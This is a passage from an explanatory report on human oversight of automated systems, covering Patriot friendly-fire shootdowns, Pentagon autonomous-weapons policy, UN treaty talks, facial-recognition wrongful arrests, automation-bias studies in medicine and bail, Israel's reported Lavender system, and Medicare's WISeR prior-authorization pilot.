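Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew checked for the coded radio signal that identifies friendly aircraft and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, killing both men on the Tornado, Kevin Main and David Williams.

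The British inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so its crew lacked other units' wider picture of the airspace. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

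The next day, an American F-16 pilot believed that an enemy radar was tracking the plane and fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Nathan White. In the account of Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted its first policy on autonomous weapons, crews had kept their launchers on standby after the Tornado's loss to prevent another mistake. When a ballistic missile seemed to appear on the screens, an officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers to ready. The track was false, possibly caused by interference between Patriot radars, but the battery was still in automatic mode and fired once its launchers were ready.

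Standby prevented the battery from firing, but a single order could lift it, and the officer who gave the order apparently didn't intend it as permission to fire. A safer design would have required a separate command to fire, or returned the battery to manual mode whenever a crew took its launchers off standby.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. With dozens of batteries operating, friendly aircraft may have crossed Patriot radars millions of times, so even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen eventually. The Army had designed the system's automatic procedures for heavy missile attacks, and they were poorly suited to airspace with few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

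The board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it. The military added satellite radio links between Patriot units and higher headquarters, and improved the software that classifies aircraft. These changes address known causes of the shootdowns, but a crew may still have only a minute to decide.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. It requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

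The directive turns several of the limits described above into requirements:

- Testers must check the hardware and software in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt.
- A weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or ask the operator before continuing.
- Operators must have clear feedback on what the system is doing, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.
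- Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it.

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them before fielding. A substantial change to the algorithm, mission, targets or operating environment can require a new review. A system changed by machine learning must also be tested again, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

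The exemptions are broad, however. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles don't need the senior review if an operator supervises them, although the testing rules still apply. A Patriot battery guarding a base is one example. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for "urgent military need". Congress now requires the Pentagon to report each waiver within 30 days, including its reasons and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

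The directive also excludes systems that aren't weapons, so it probably doesn't cover software such as Maven, which recommends targets for people to approve. The policy could require years of testing for a missile that selects its own target and none for the software that put a school on a list of targets, even though both can lead to the same loss. Outsiders also have little evidence of how well the reviews work, because the Pentagon has disclosed very little about which weapons have gone through them (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026).

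On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, in which he told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. He also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the 2023 directive and called for annual reviews afterwards, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The deadline fell in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has completed the update, so the 2023 text may no longer fully reflect current policy.

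A week after the memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to warn Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth against a rushed revision that shortened testing or limited human judgement. According to his office, one of his questions was how the new version would prevent friendly fire. The concern is reasonable because, in the Patriot cases, better testing against ordinary air traffic might have shown that the criteria for identifying missiles were too broad. Faster approval could still save lives if it delivered a better defensive weapon sooner, but the Pentagon would need test results to know that the weapon was better.

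Congress has also considered rules on autonomous weapons. A Senate committee approved a defence bill that includes such rules, while the House version is less detailed and would mainly require the Pentagon to update the directive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described the new rules' prospects as uncertain.

The Pentagon is preparing to use more autonomous weapons. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December that officials had set deadlines for the plan, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the military isn't publicly known to have put any frontier AI model inside an autonomous weapon. Anthropic has refused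 to allow that use of its models.

### The UN talks

A national directive binds only one country's forces, and that country can rewrite it in 90 days. Governments have spent more than ten years discussing international rules for weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member states.

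Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users can't adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, with human supervisors able to step in and switch the weapon off. The Pentagon's directive has similar controls on time, area and deactivation, but it allows senior officials to approve weapons that target people.

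At the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, most participating governments argued that the existing laws of war weren't written for automated targeting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding agreement, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that the talks must also respect states' defence interests.

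The CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The conference began with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how supporters gave up one part after another during the final night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

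The final agreement gives a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument by consensus. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states hadn't agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

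The Swiss have a point, since governments will now work on an actual text. But the United States and Russia can each still block a binding result in 2028, and neither has given much sign of changing its position. Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. Governments did that for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Neither the United States nor Russia joined either treaty, so a similar agreement on autonomous weapons might not bind the countries whose weapons matter most.

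## Designing human review that can stop a wrong decision

Utah's hard stops, a court tool that returns no score and the Pentagon's rule on human judgement all depend on a person to recognise and stop a wrong decision. Laws and police policies rely heavily on human review, although engineers rank it last among safeguards, so designers need to know when reviewers catch errors and when they just approve them.

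### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to check each case. If software decides 10,000 cases a day and a proper check takes five minutes, the agency needs about 104 people working eight-hour shifts. If it employs ten, each case gets about 29 seconds. Whoever sets the staffing budget therefore also limits how good the review can be.

Reviewers also need information that the software didn't supply. If a patient leaves a pregnancy out of the answers they type into a renewal system, a pharmacist can't discover it from those answers but might by phoning the patient. Reviewers also need the competence to judge that information and the authority to overrule the software, because a nurse who may only add a comment to the file can't stop a wrong decision.

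Finally, reviewers must not face worse consequences for overruling the software than for agreeing with it, as doctors can when they prescribe despite a high opioid score. Clinicians reviewing Medicare denials have worked under targets that discouraged them from departing from an algorithm.

The difference between good and bad review is easy to calculate. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong.

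| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct decisions wrongly overturned | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 50 (5.0%) |
| Catches 80% of errors | 40 | 0 | 10 (1.0%) |
| Defers, and catches 30% | 15 | 0 | 35 (3.5%) |
| Catches 80%, but overturns 2% of correct decisions | 40 | 19 | 29 (2.9%) |
| Catches 80%, but overturns 5% of correct decisions | 40 | 48 | 58 (5.8%) |

The last reviewer is good at spotting errors but still leaves more wrong decisions than the software would alone. Correct decisions are so much more common than wrong ones that a reviewer who catches 40 errors will introduce more errors than that by overturning more than about 4% of the correct decisions. The table treats all errors as equally serious, though a court may not.

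More accurate software can also make reviewers worse at catching its errors. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner. A reviewer whose software is wrong once in 1,000 cases faces the same difficulty, on top of automation bias.

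### Why a face search finds someone who isn't there

Face recognition software turns the face in a photograph into a string of numbers called a template, compares it with the template of every picture in a collection, and ranks the pictures by similarity. Some picture always comes first, even if the offender is not in the collection and every face on the list belongs to somebody else, as Robert Dillon's lawyers point out in the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in his lawsuit over his arrest in Florida.

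A larger collection is more likely to include the offender, but also more likely to include a stranger who looks very similar. FACES, a system that at least 196 law enforcement agencies could search in 2022, held more than 38.5 million images. If only one in a million comparisons between different people scored high enough to report, a search of that collection would still return about 38 pictures of strangers.

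Police can reduce this problem by setting a minimum score, below which the software reports nobody. The British government's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software that searches about 19 million custody pictures says that, at the setting police used, the software found the right person in more than 99% of searches for people whose picture was in the collection. The National Physical Laboratory, which ran the tests, found that when the person's picture was absent, the software wrongly returned somebody in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people.

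A higher minimum score would narrow that gap but miss some offenders. According to documents reported by the *Guardian* in December 2025, British police chiefs raised the minimum, then reversed the change when forces complained. The share of searches that produced a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%. Detectives notice the leads they lose under a stricter setting, but not the innocent people it leaves alone. The government has since bought a new algorithm that it says can run without significant differences between groups.

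### Jacksonville and the "lead only" policy

In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. A face search on grainy security footage listed Dillon, a commercial crabber, as a possible match, and in July 2024 an officer applied for a warrant. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and says he had never been to the city. He spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to pay for his release. Prosecutors later dropped the charge.

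The police department's written policy called such results "strictly investigative leads" and required officers to act on the agency's own identification of the suspect rather than on the search result alone. Dillon's lawyers argue that the policy left out everything an officer would need to know: how clear the photograph must be, what other evidence to find, what to tell the judge, and which supervisor should check the application. An officer could comply by looking at the two photographs and deciding that they showed the same man, which is a weak check because the software had picked the second photograph for its resemblance to the first. According to the complaint, even professional face examiners make errors about 30% of the time in simulated searches.

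Police then showed a witness a set of photographs that included Dillon's. A witness who sees a lookalike is likely to repeat the software's mistake, and according to the complaint, police make this worse by choosing the other photographs, called fillers, for their resemblance to the suspect. When software has picked an innocent suspect who looks like the offender, the fillers resemble the offender only because they resemble the suspect, so the suspect will usually be the closest match in the set.

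A witness's pick can lose much of its value as evidence this way. Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an innocent suspect whom police found without a face search 10% of the time. A pick is then six times as likely if the suspect is guilty. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike from a face search whom witnesses pick 50% of the time, a pick is only 1.2 times as likely if the suspect is guilty, so it is almost worthless as evidence. In more than half of the 15 publicly known wrongful arrests after face searches in the United States, a witness picked the wrong person from such a set. According to the complaint in Dillon's case, the witness hadn't seen the crime.

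Some of the available evidence suggested that Dillon was not the offender. The offender was reportedly a regular customer at the restaurant, which would be odd for someone living 300 miles away, and a search of number plate records suggested that Dillon's vehicles weren't in the county around the day of the crime. According to the complaint, the officer left this evidence out of the application, so the judge could not weigh it. These are one side's allegations. If they are true, the department already had the independent information that good review requires, and the review failed because one officer could decide whether anyone else saw it.

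The Jacksonville sheriff's office, which ran searches for the smaller department, faces criticism over another arrest. Its officers had Jalil Richardson brought from Charlotte, North Carolina, after a face search in a car theft case. He spent nearly three months in jail before the state attorney dropped all charges in May 2026. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, blames police for treating possible matches as probable cause, the level of suspicion that American law requires for an arrest.

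Detroit and Indiana have a stricter rule that forbids police to arrest anyone based only on a face search followed by a photo line-up. This closes the gap that the hazard analysis of face searches also exposed. An officer can tell whether a warrant complies with the rule, which is hard to do with an instruction to treat matches as leads.

### The Kentucky ruling

Judges are the last reviewers before an arrest, and they depend on what detectives tell them. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for allegedly trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank.

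ID Tech reports that on 6 November 2026 the federal judge S. Chad Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they broke clearly established law. Meredith saw good reason to think nobody would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

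The ruling strengthens review because a detective who hides the weakness of a match may now have to pay damages, but other courts don't have to follow it. Meredith was deciding whether the lawsuit could continue, so he had to assume that Osorio's account was true, and the detective denies wrongdoing. The ruling also leaves open what counts as corroboration, so a detective could still cite a witness who chose the lookalike's photograph.

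In an earlier Ohio murder case, police watching street cameras thought a man looked like the shooter. They got a clearer picture of his face from a shop he had visited, and a Clearview search produced his name, Tolbert. According to Techdirt's *Ohio Judge*, a judge ruled that this didn't amount to probable cause for a search warrant. Even a correct match would only have identified the man in the shop. Police had linked him to the shooter by his build, hair, clothing and walk.

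### What British inspectors found

In Britain, a trained operator should compare the pictures, and then an investigator should review the match and look for other evidence. This looks safer than relying on one detective. When the government published its test results in December 2025, it relied on these manual checks to protect people from the software's bias, and police reissued their training and guidance.

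His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, reported on officers' checks of facial recognition matches in November 2026. Some officers relied on possible matches without checking them enough, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a software vendor's account of the inspection. Forces didn't always record their searches, and some kept custody pictures they should have deleted. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. So the officers' checks, which were meant to compensate for this bias, were unreliable in at least some forces.

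The findings fit those of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data regulator, which audited police use of face recognition earlier in the year. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reported gaps in oversight, training and records. Searches on stored images complied less well than live camera systems.

British police ran 291,341 searches on stored images in the year to March 2026, and the software returned at least one possible match in 74% of them. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives a figure of 252,798 searches for 2024. In the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's earlier *Joint assurance review*, 81 of 4,006 searches, or 2%, produced a positive match, meaning that they led to a recorded match or lead. The two percentages measure different things, and neither shows how many innocent people police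 investigated.

Police forces would have to record every candidate match, who accepted or rejected it, and whether the person turned out to be the offender. Inspectors could then calculate how often each force's reviewers catch a wrong match. The government plans a new law and a single oversight body. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked what the promised meaningful oversight would look like in practice. A duty to publish those catch rates would be a good start.

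### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Police records show that review can fail, but not how often, because nobody deliberately gives detectives false matches to see what they do. Medical researchers have run that kind of experiment.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. Half the doctors, chosen at random, received sound advice throughout, while the others received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three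 flawed cases, the second group scored about 28 points lower on those cases.

These doctors had more training than most reviewers get, worked without patients waiting, and were free to ignore the advice. But the trial was small, and because it had no group without AI, it can't show whether doctors would do better with no advice than with advice that is sometimes wrong.

A larger experiment does allow that comparison. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. The clinicians were 73.0% accurate on their own. A good model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while a deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed heart failure whenever a patient was obese, lowered it by 11.3 points. Some clinicians also saw which part of the X-ray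 had influenced the model. With the biased model, the highlighted part was often irrelevant, which should have warned them, but seeing it made no statistically clear difference to their accuracy.

Experienced reviewers catch more of an AI's errors than novices do, but they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans after showing them suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly for 20% of the scans and the most experienced for 46%. A hospital that relies on senior staff to catch errors should expect them to miss around half of the most convincing ones.

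Reviewers may also lose the skill that makes them useful. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), at four Polish clinics that introduced software to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. Doctors there still did some examinations without the software, so the researchers could measure their unaided performance. In the three months before the software arrived, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without the software.

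That is about a fifth fewer patients with a detected adenoma. The study wasn't randomised, and the patients in the second period may have been healthier or the doctors busier, so the software may not have caused the whole fall. If the software did cause it, the effect appeared within months among doctors who had each done more than 2,000 examinations. A clinic could protect the skill by scheduling regular sessions without the software, which it would need anyway to prepare for days when it has to switch the software off.

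People and AI can still work well together. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each scan. In the other kind, one radiologist read every scan and software chose the riskiest ones for a second reader. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in 2026 that cancers appearing between screenings were slightly rarer with the software, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. The radiologists also had much less to read.

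### Judges who see a risk score

Doctors in these experiments often followed the software too readily. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, suggests that judges may do the opposite. The county used the Public Safety Assessment, a points system based on nine facts such as age and past convictions, to predict whether someone would miss court or be arrested again. In about half the cases, chosen at random, the judge saw the score and a recommendation.

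Imai, Jiang and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (2023). Showing the judge the algorithm's risk score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' later behaviour. There was weak evidence that showing the score may have led to milder decisions for women and harsher ones for men rated as risky.

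A later analysis of the same trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025) by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, found that the score did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate. Following the recommendation automatically would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, whether or not the judge saw the score.

The Wisconsin tool adds up a few points, so the trial provides little evidence about what a better model could do. In the New York study by Kleinberg and colleagues, which the trial seems to contradict, an algorithm trained on a large set of records outperformed judges by a wide margin. The trial does show that a court can buy a risk score, require judges to look at it and change almost nothing. A supplier's estimate of jail places saved should therefore come from a trial with real judges.

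### Lavender

A disturbing account of human review comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published *"Lavender"*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a system, also called Lavender, that scored people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled that of known militants. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects in the first weeks of the war.

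According to these officers, the army approved broad use of the list after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90% of them correct. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and mainly checked that the person was a man. At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. If 10% of them were wrong, the list would have included 3,700 people without the supposed link to militants, and checking for men could have caught only the women among them.

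The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently examine each target and confirm that it is lawful. The two accounts may partly describe the same software in different words, but they can't both be right about the review, because nobody can examine intelligence independently in 20 seconds.

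The officers' accounts agree in many details, but outsiders can't check them, and the military hasn't published the review times or error rates that would confirm or refute them. An army that wanted to rebut such claims could let a security-cleared inspector read its logs, which would show how long each officer had a file open and how often anyone rejected a name.

### Comparing the remedies

Agencies can improve review in several ways, and each deals with a different weakness.

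| Remedy | What it improves | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the case before seeing the output | Keeps the software's answer from becoming the starting point | Takes longer, and the reviewer can still switch to a wrong answer |
| Mix in test cases with known errors | Measures how many errors reviewers catch | Covers only the kinds of error somebody thought to include |
| Use two independent reviewers | Catches errors that one person misses | Doubles the cost and adds little if both see the same output first |
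| Cap the cases each reviewer handles | Protects time for each case | Creates a queue, and nobody can be sure how reviewers use the time |

Some experimental evidence supports having reviewers judge a case before they see the software's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), gave 199 people a task with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. Making some of them decide before they saw the advice, or wait for it, reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. People still followed some wrong suggestions, and they liked the most effective designs least. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether 70 clinicians did better seeing the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. Those who saw it first were 85% accurate and those who saw it second 82%, compared with 75% for clinicians who used ordinary references.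 But the AI in that study was usually right, so the trial provides little evidence on protection from bad advice. Judging first makes most sense where the software's errors are hard to spot after seeing its output, as they are once a detective has looked at a convincing lookalike.

Most agencies should start with test cases, which show whether the other remedies are needed. Airports do this by adding false images of weapons to baggage scans. If a team catches 15 of 50 planted errors, its catch rate is about 30%, with a plausible range of 19% to 44%. That is precise enough to distinguish a deferential team from one that catches 80%. The agency must intercept each planted case before it affects anyone. Instead of sending false applications to a judge, police could use solved cases in which the offender's picture is missing from the collection.

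A few such tests could have exposed the failure in ETS's English-test reviews within days. The company could have given its reviewers recordings of people whose identity was known, labelled as if the software had flagged them. If the reviewers had cleared none of them, ETS would have learned that their agreement with the software was worthless as evidence. Instead, the government acted on ETS's verdicts on about 58,000 tests. The National Audit Office reported that by 2019 tribunals had heard about 12,500 appeals and more than 3,500 people had won. Some won on grounds other than innocence, so the number of innocent people remains unknown.

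ETS had two reviewers, and either could prevent an "invalid" verdict by disagreeing. This arrangement works well if the reviewers err independently. If each catches 80% of errors and one objection is enough to stop a decision, only 2 of 50 errors get through. If both must object, 18 get through, more than the 10 a single reviewer would miss. But two people who both know that the software has flagged a recording may make the same mistake, and the second opinion then adds nothing. The second reviewer should therefore see neither the software's output nor the first reviewer's verdict.

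Workload caps are simple to enforce and guard against the 29-second review. A target for how many decisions reviewers overturn, which some managers may prefer, is a poor substitute because a reviewer who must overturn 5% of cases will do so even in a week when the software makes no mistakes.

### Who takes the blame

Some scholars think that rules requiring human oversight do more harm than good. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, and that the rules therefore make a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and give its makers and buyers somebody else to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that title. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver, Elish argues, the human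 operator takes the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

Evidence from facial recognition searches supports much of this. British ministers cited manual checks when their algorithm proved biased. The Kentucky lawsuit is against a detective, though his department chose the software and wrote the policy.

People sometimes stop catastrophes that no designer foresaw. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. Within a few minutes the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles and partly because ground radar showed nothing. He had the competence to assess the warning and a second source of information to check it against. His superiors later reprimanded him for failing to keep up his log, which was unlikely to encourage other officers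 to act as he did.

Removing the reviewer would also leave some victims with nobody to hold responsible. Courts have long judged whether officers acted reasonably, but they have very little experience applying that test to an algorithm.

Green doesn't propose removing people either. He would make an agency show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works in tests. The burden of proof would then fall on the people who choose the system, as it should, because they control the staffing, the training and the information on the reviewer's screen. Liability can fall on them too. Dillon's lawyers are suing the city and the sheriff as well as two individual officers, and argue that both police agencies lacked adequate safeguards. If that claim succeeds, a department that has a "lead only" policy but no procedure for carrying it out will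 have a financial reason to write one.

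## Preventing misuse by owners and operators

The people who choose and run a system are well placed to misuse it. An outsider who wants to search a police database has to break in, while an officer already has a password, a plausible reason to search and colleagues who are unlikely to ask questions. A company that operates a system can change the settings or its staff's targets without anyone outside noticing. Ordinary security measures do little to prevent such misuse because they are designed to stop outsiders.

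Insiders misuse systems in three main ways. An organisation may profit from its software's harmful results, which gives managers a reason not to correct them. It may let the system gradually spread to uses that nobody approved, known as function creep. Or an individual employee may use official access for private ends.

### How WISeR pays its contractors

In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the public health insurance for older and disabled Americans, began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The pilot runs in Washington, Texas, Oklahoma, Ohio, New Jersey and Arizona. Doctors there who want to be sure that Medicare will pay must first get approval for certain treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain. Six private companies, one in each state, review the requests with the help of AI. The pilot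 covers about 6.4 million people, according to Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*.

CMS chose treatments that it considers prone to fraud or waste. It also had some reason to expect faster decisions. CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) reports that some private insurers with similar technology approved clear-cut requests almost instantly.

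The trouble lies in how the companies earn their money. A contractor receives nothing for approving a request. For a denial that stands, CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide* gives this formula:

payment = average Medicare spending on the treatment × (1 − share of claims already denied in 2025) × 25% × quality multiplier

Suppose a treatment costs Medicare $1,000 and the state's claims processor denied 5% of claims for it in 2025. A contractor with a good score for quality earns $237.50 for each denial. The worst possible score reduces that to 90%, or $213.75. The contractor could make up the difference by issuing about 11% more denials.

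CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards. A licensed clinician must review every denial, and CMS audits the decisions and can withhold payment or expel a contractor for poor work. The contractor loses its payment if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and succeeds, or if Medicare pays after an appeal. It also pays for reviewing every resubmission, which CMS argues gives it a reason to decide correctly the first time.

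These safeguards discourage denials that a doctor is likely to fight. But if the doctor gives up, the operator earns as much from a wrong denial as from a right one. Appealing is also risky, because the doctor must first provide the treatment and bill Medicare, which will refuse to pay.

Doctors who submit at least ten requests and win approval for 90% of them can become exempt from review. The contractor that decides these requests earns nothing from those of exempt doctors, so it also has a financial reason to keep a doctor's approval rate below 90%.

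### The first months of the pilot

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records of Medicare's AI prior authorization pilot. CMS expects contractors to answer a request within three days, but *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes status reports with many late answers, including one that took 83 days. Two contractors together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Virtix Health, the contractor for Washington state, denied more requests than it approved.

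A later release contained CMS's letters to four of the six contractors. The table draws on Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (2026).

| Contractor | What CMS wrote in early 2026 | Written reply in the release |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaited a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and had resolved most of the causes |
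| Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems after a late start, which it said did not affect clinical reviews |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Some letters were blank or incomplete, and its denial patterns raised questions | None |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal was still closed after a month's extension | None |

Innovaccer had warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and not fully tested. When CMS refused to delay, the company said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Automatic approval was a reasonable safe default for patients who needed treatment, though it gave up the savings. Ohio doctors still reported long waits, including one who had waited more than six weeks for the tracking number that goes on the bill.

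Virtix Health defends its work in *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model*, pointing out that the pilot's rules let AI approve a request but not deny one, and attributing most denials to incomplete paperwork. Virtix's average response time fell from 8.97 days in the first weeks to 0.51 days by week 11. CMS nevertheless ordered it to produce a corrective action plan. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) notes that the agency's findings concerned missed deadlines and other operational failures rather than the AI's accuracy.

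Approval rates vary widely and are hard to interpret. According to EFF's lawsuit, approvals in Texas were 62% initially and 84% after human review, compared with more than 92% in private Medicare plans. If those figures are right, human reviewers approved more than half of the requests that had not passed at first, so they weren't simply following the software. The comparison with private plans is weak because CMS picked WISeR's treatments for being questionable. In Oklahoma, the contractor Humata told Think Global Health that it approved 88% of requests immediately. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports a narrower claim, that the 88% covers cases in which the clinical data supports approval.

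### What happened to patients

Doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited. In Washington, 16 hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. The *WISeR Snapshot Report* from Senator Cantwell's office describes one Washington patient, a retired mailman named Edgerly, who could not drive or leave the house because of back pain. The contractor denied an injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the application. Edgerly could walk again after the injection.

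This is good evidence that the pilot delayed some needed treatment, but it doesn't show how often. The doctors who filled in a feedback form may have had worse experiences than those who didn't, and a senator who opposes the pilot published the hospital survey. Hanson points out that CMS's letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care or track individual patients' outcomes. Some of the 20,000 denials may have spared people a useless procedure. Finding out how many were wrong would require independent clinicians to review a random sample without knowing the contractor's decisions, and someone to follow the patients.

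The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, ruled in May 2026 that CMS should have sent the notice creating WISeR to Congress before it took effect. The health department had called the notice guidance, but *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) concluded that it "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to companies with new technology and a financial interest in cutting spending. GAO was judging what the pilot could do and considered its actual effect on decisions unclear. But an engineer at one of the contractors told Think Global Health that CMS employees make the final decisions and that the AI does little more than older text-analysis software.

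The ruling didn't stop the WISeR pilot. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering the pilot's repeal. A House committee had approved a ban on funding it, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December 2026.

### Misuse or bad design

Whether WISeR counts as misuse depends on intent. Hoffmann treats intent as a spectrum from unforeseeable accidents to deliberate harm, with many cases of negligence or recklessness in between, and counts doubtful cases as unintentional.

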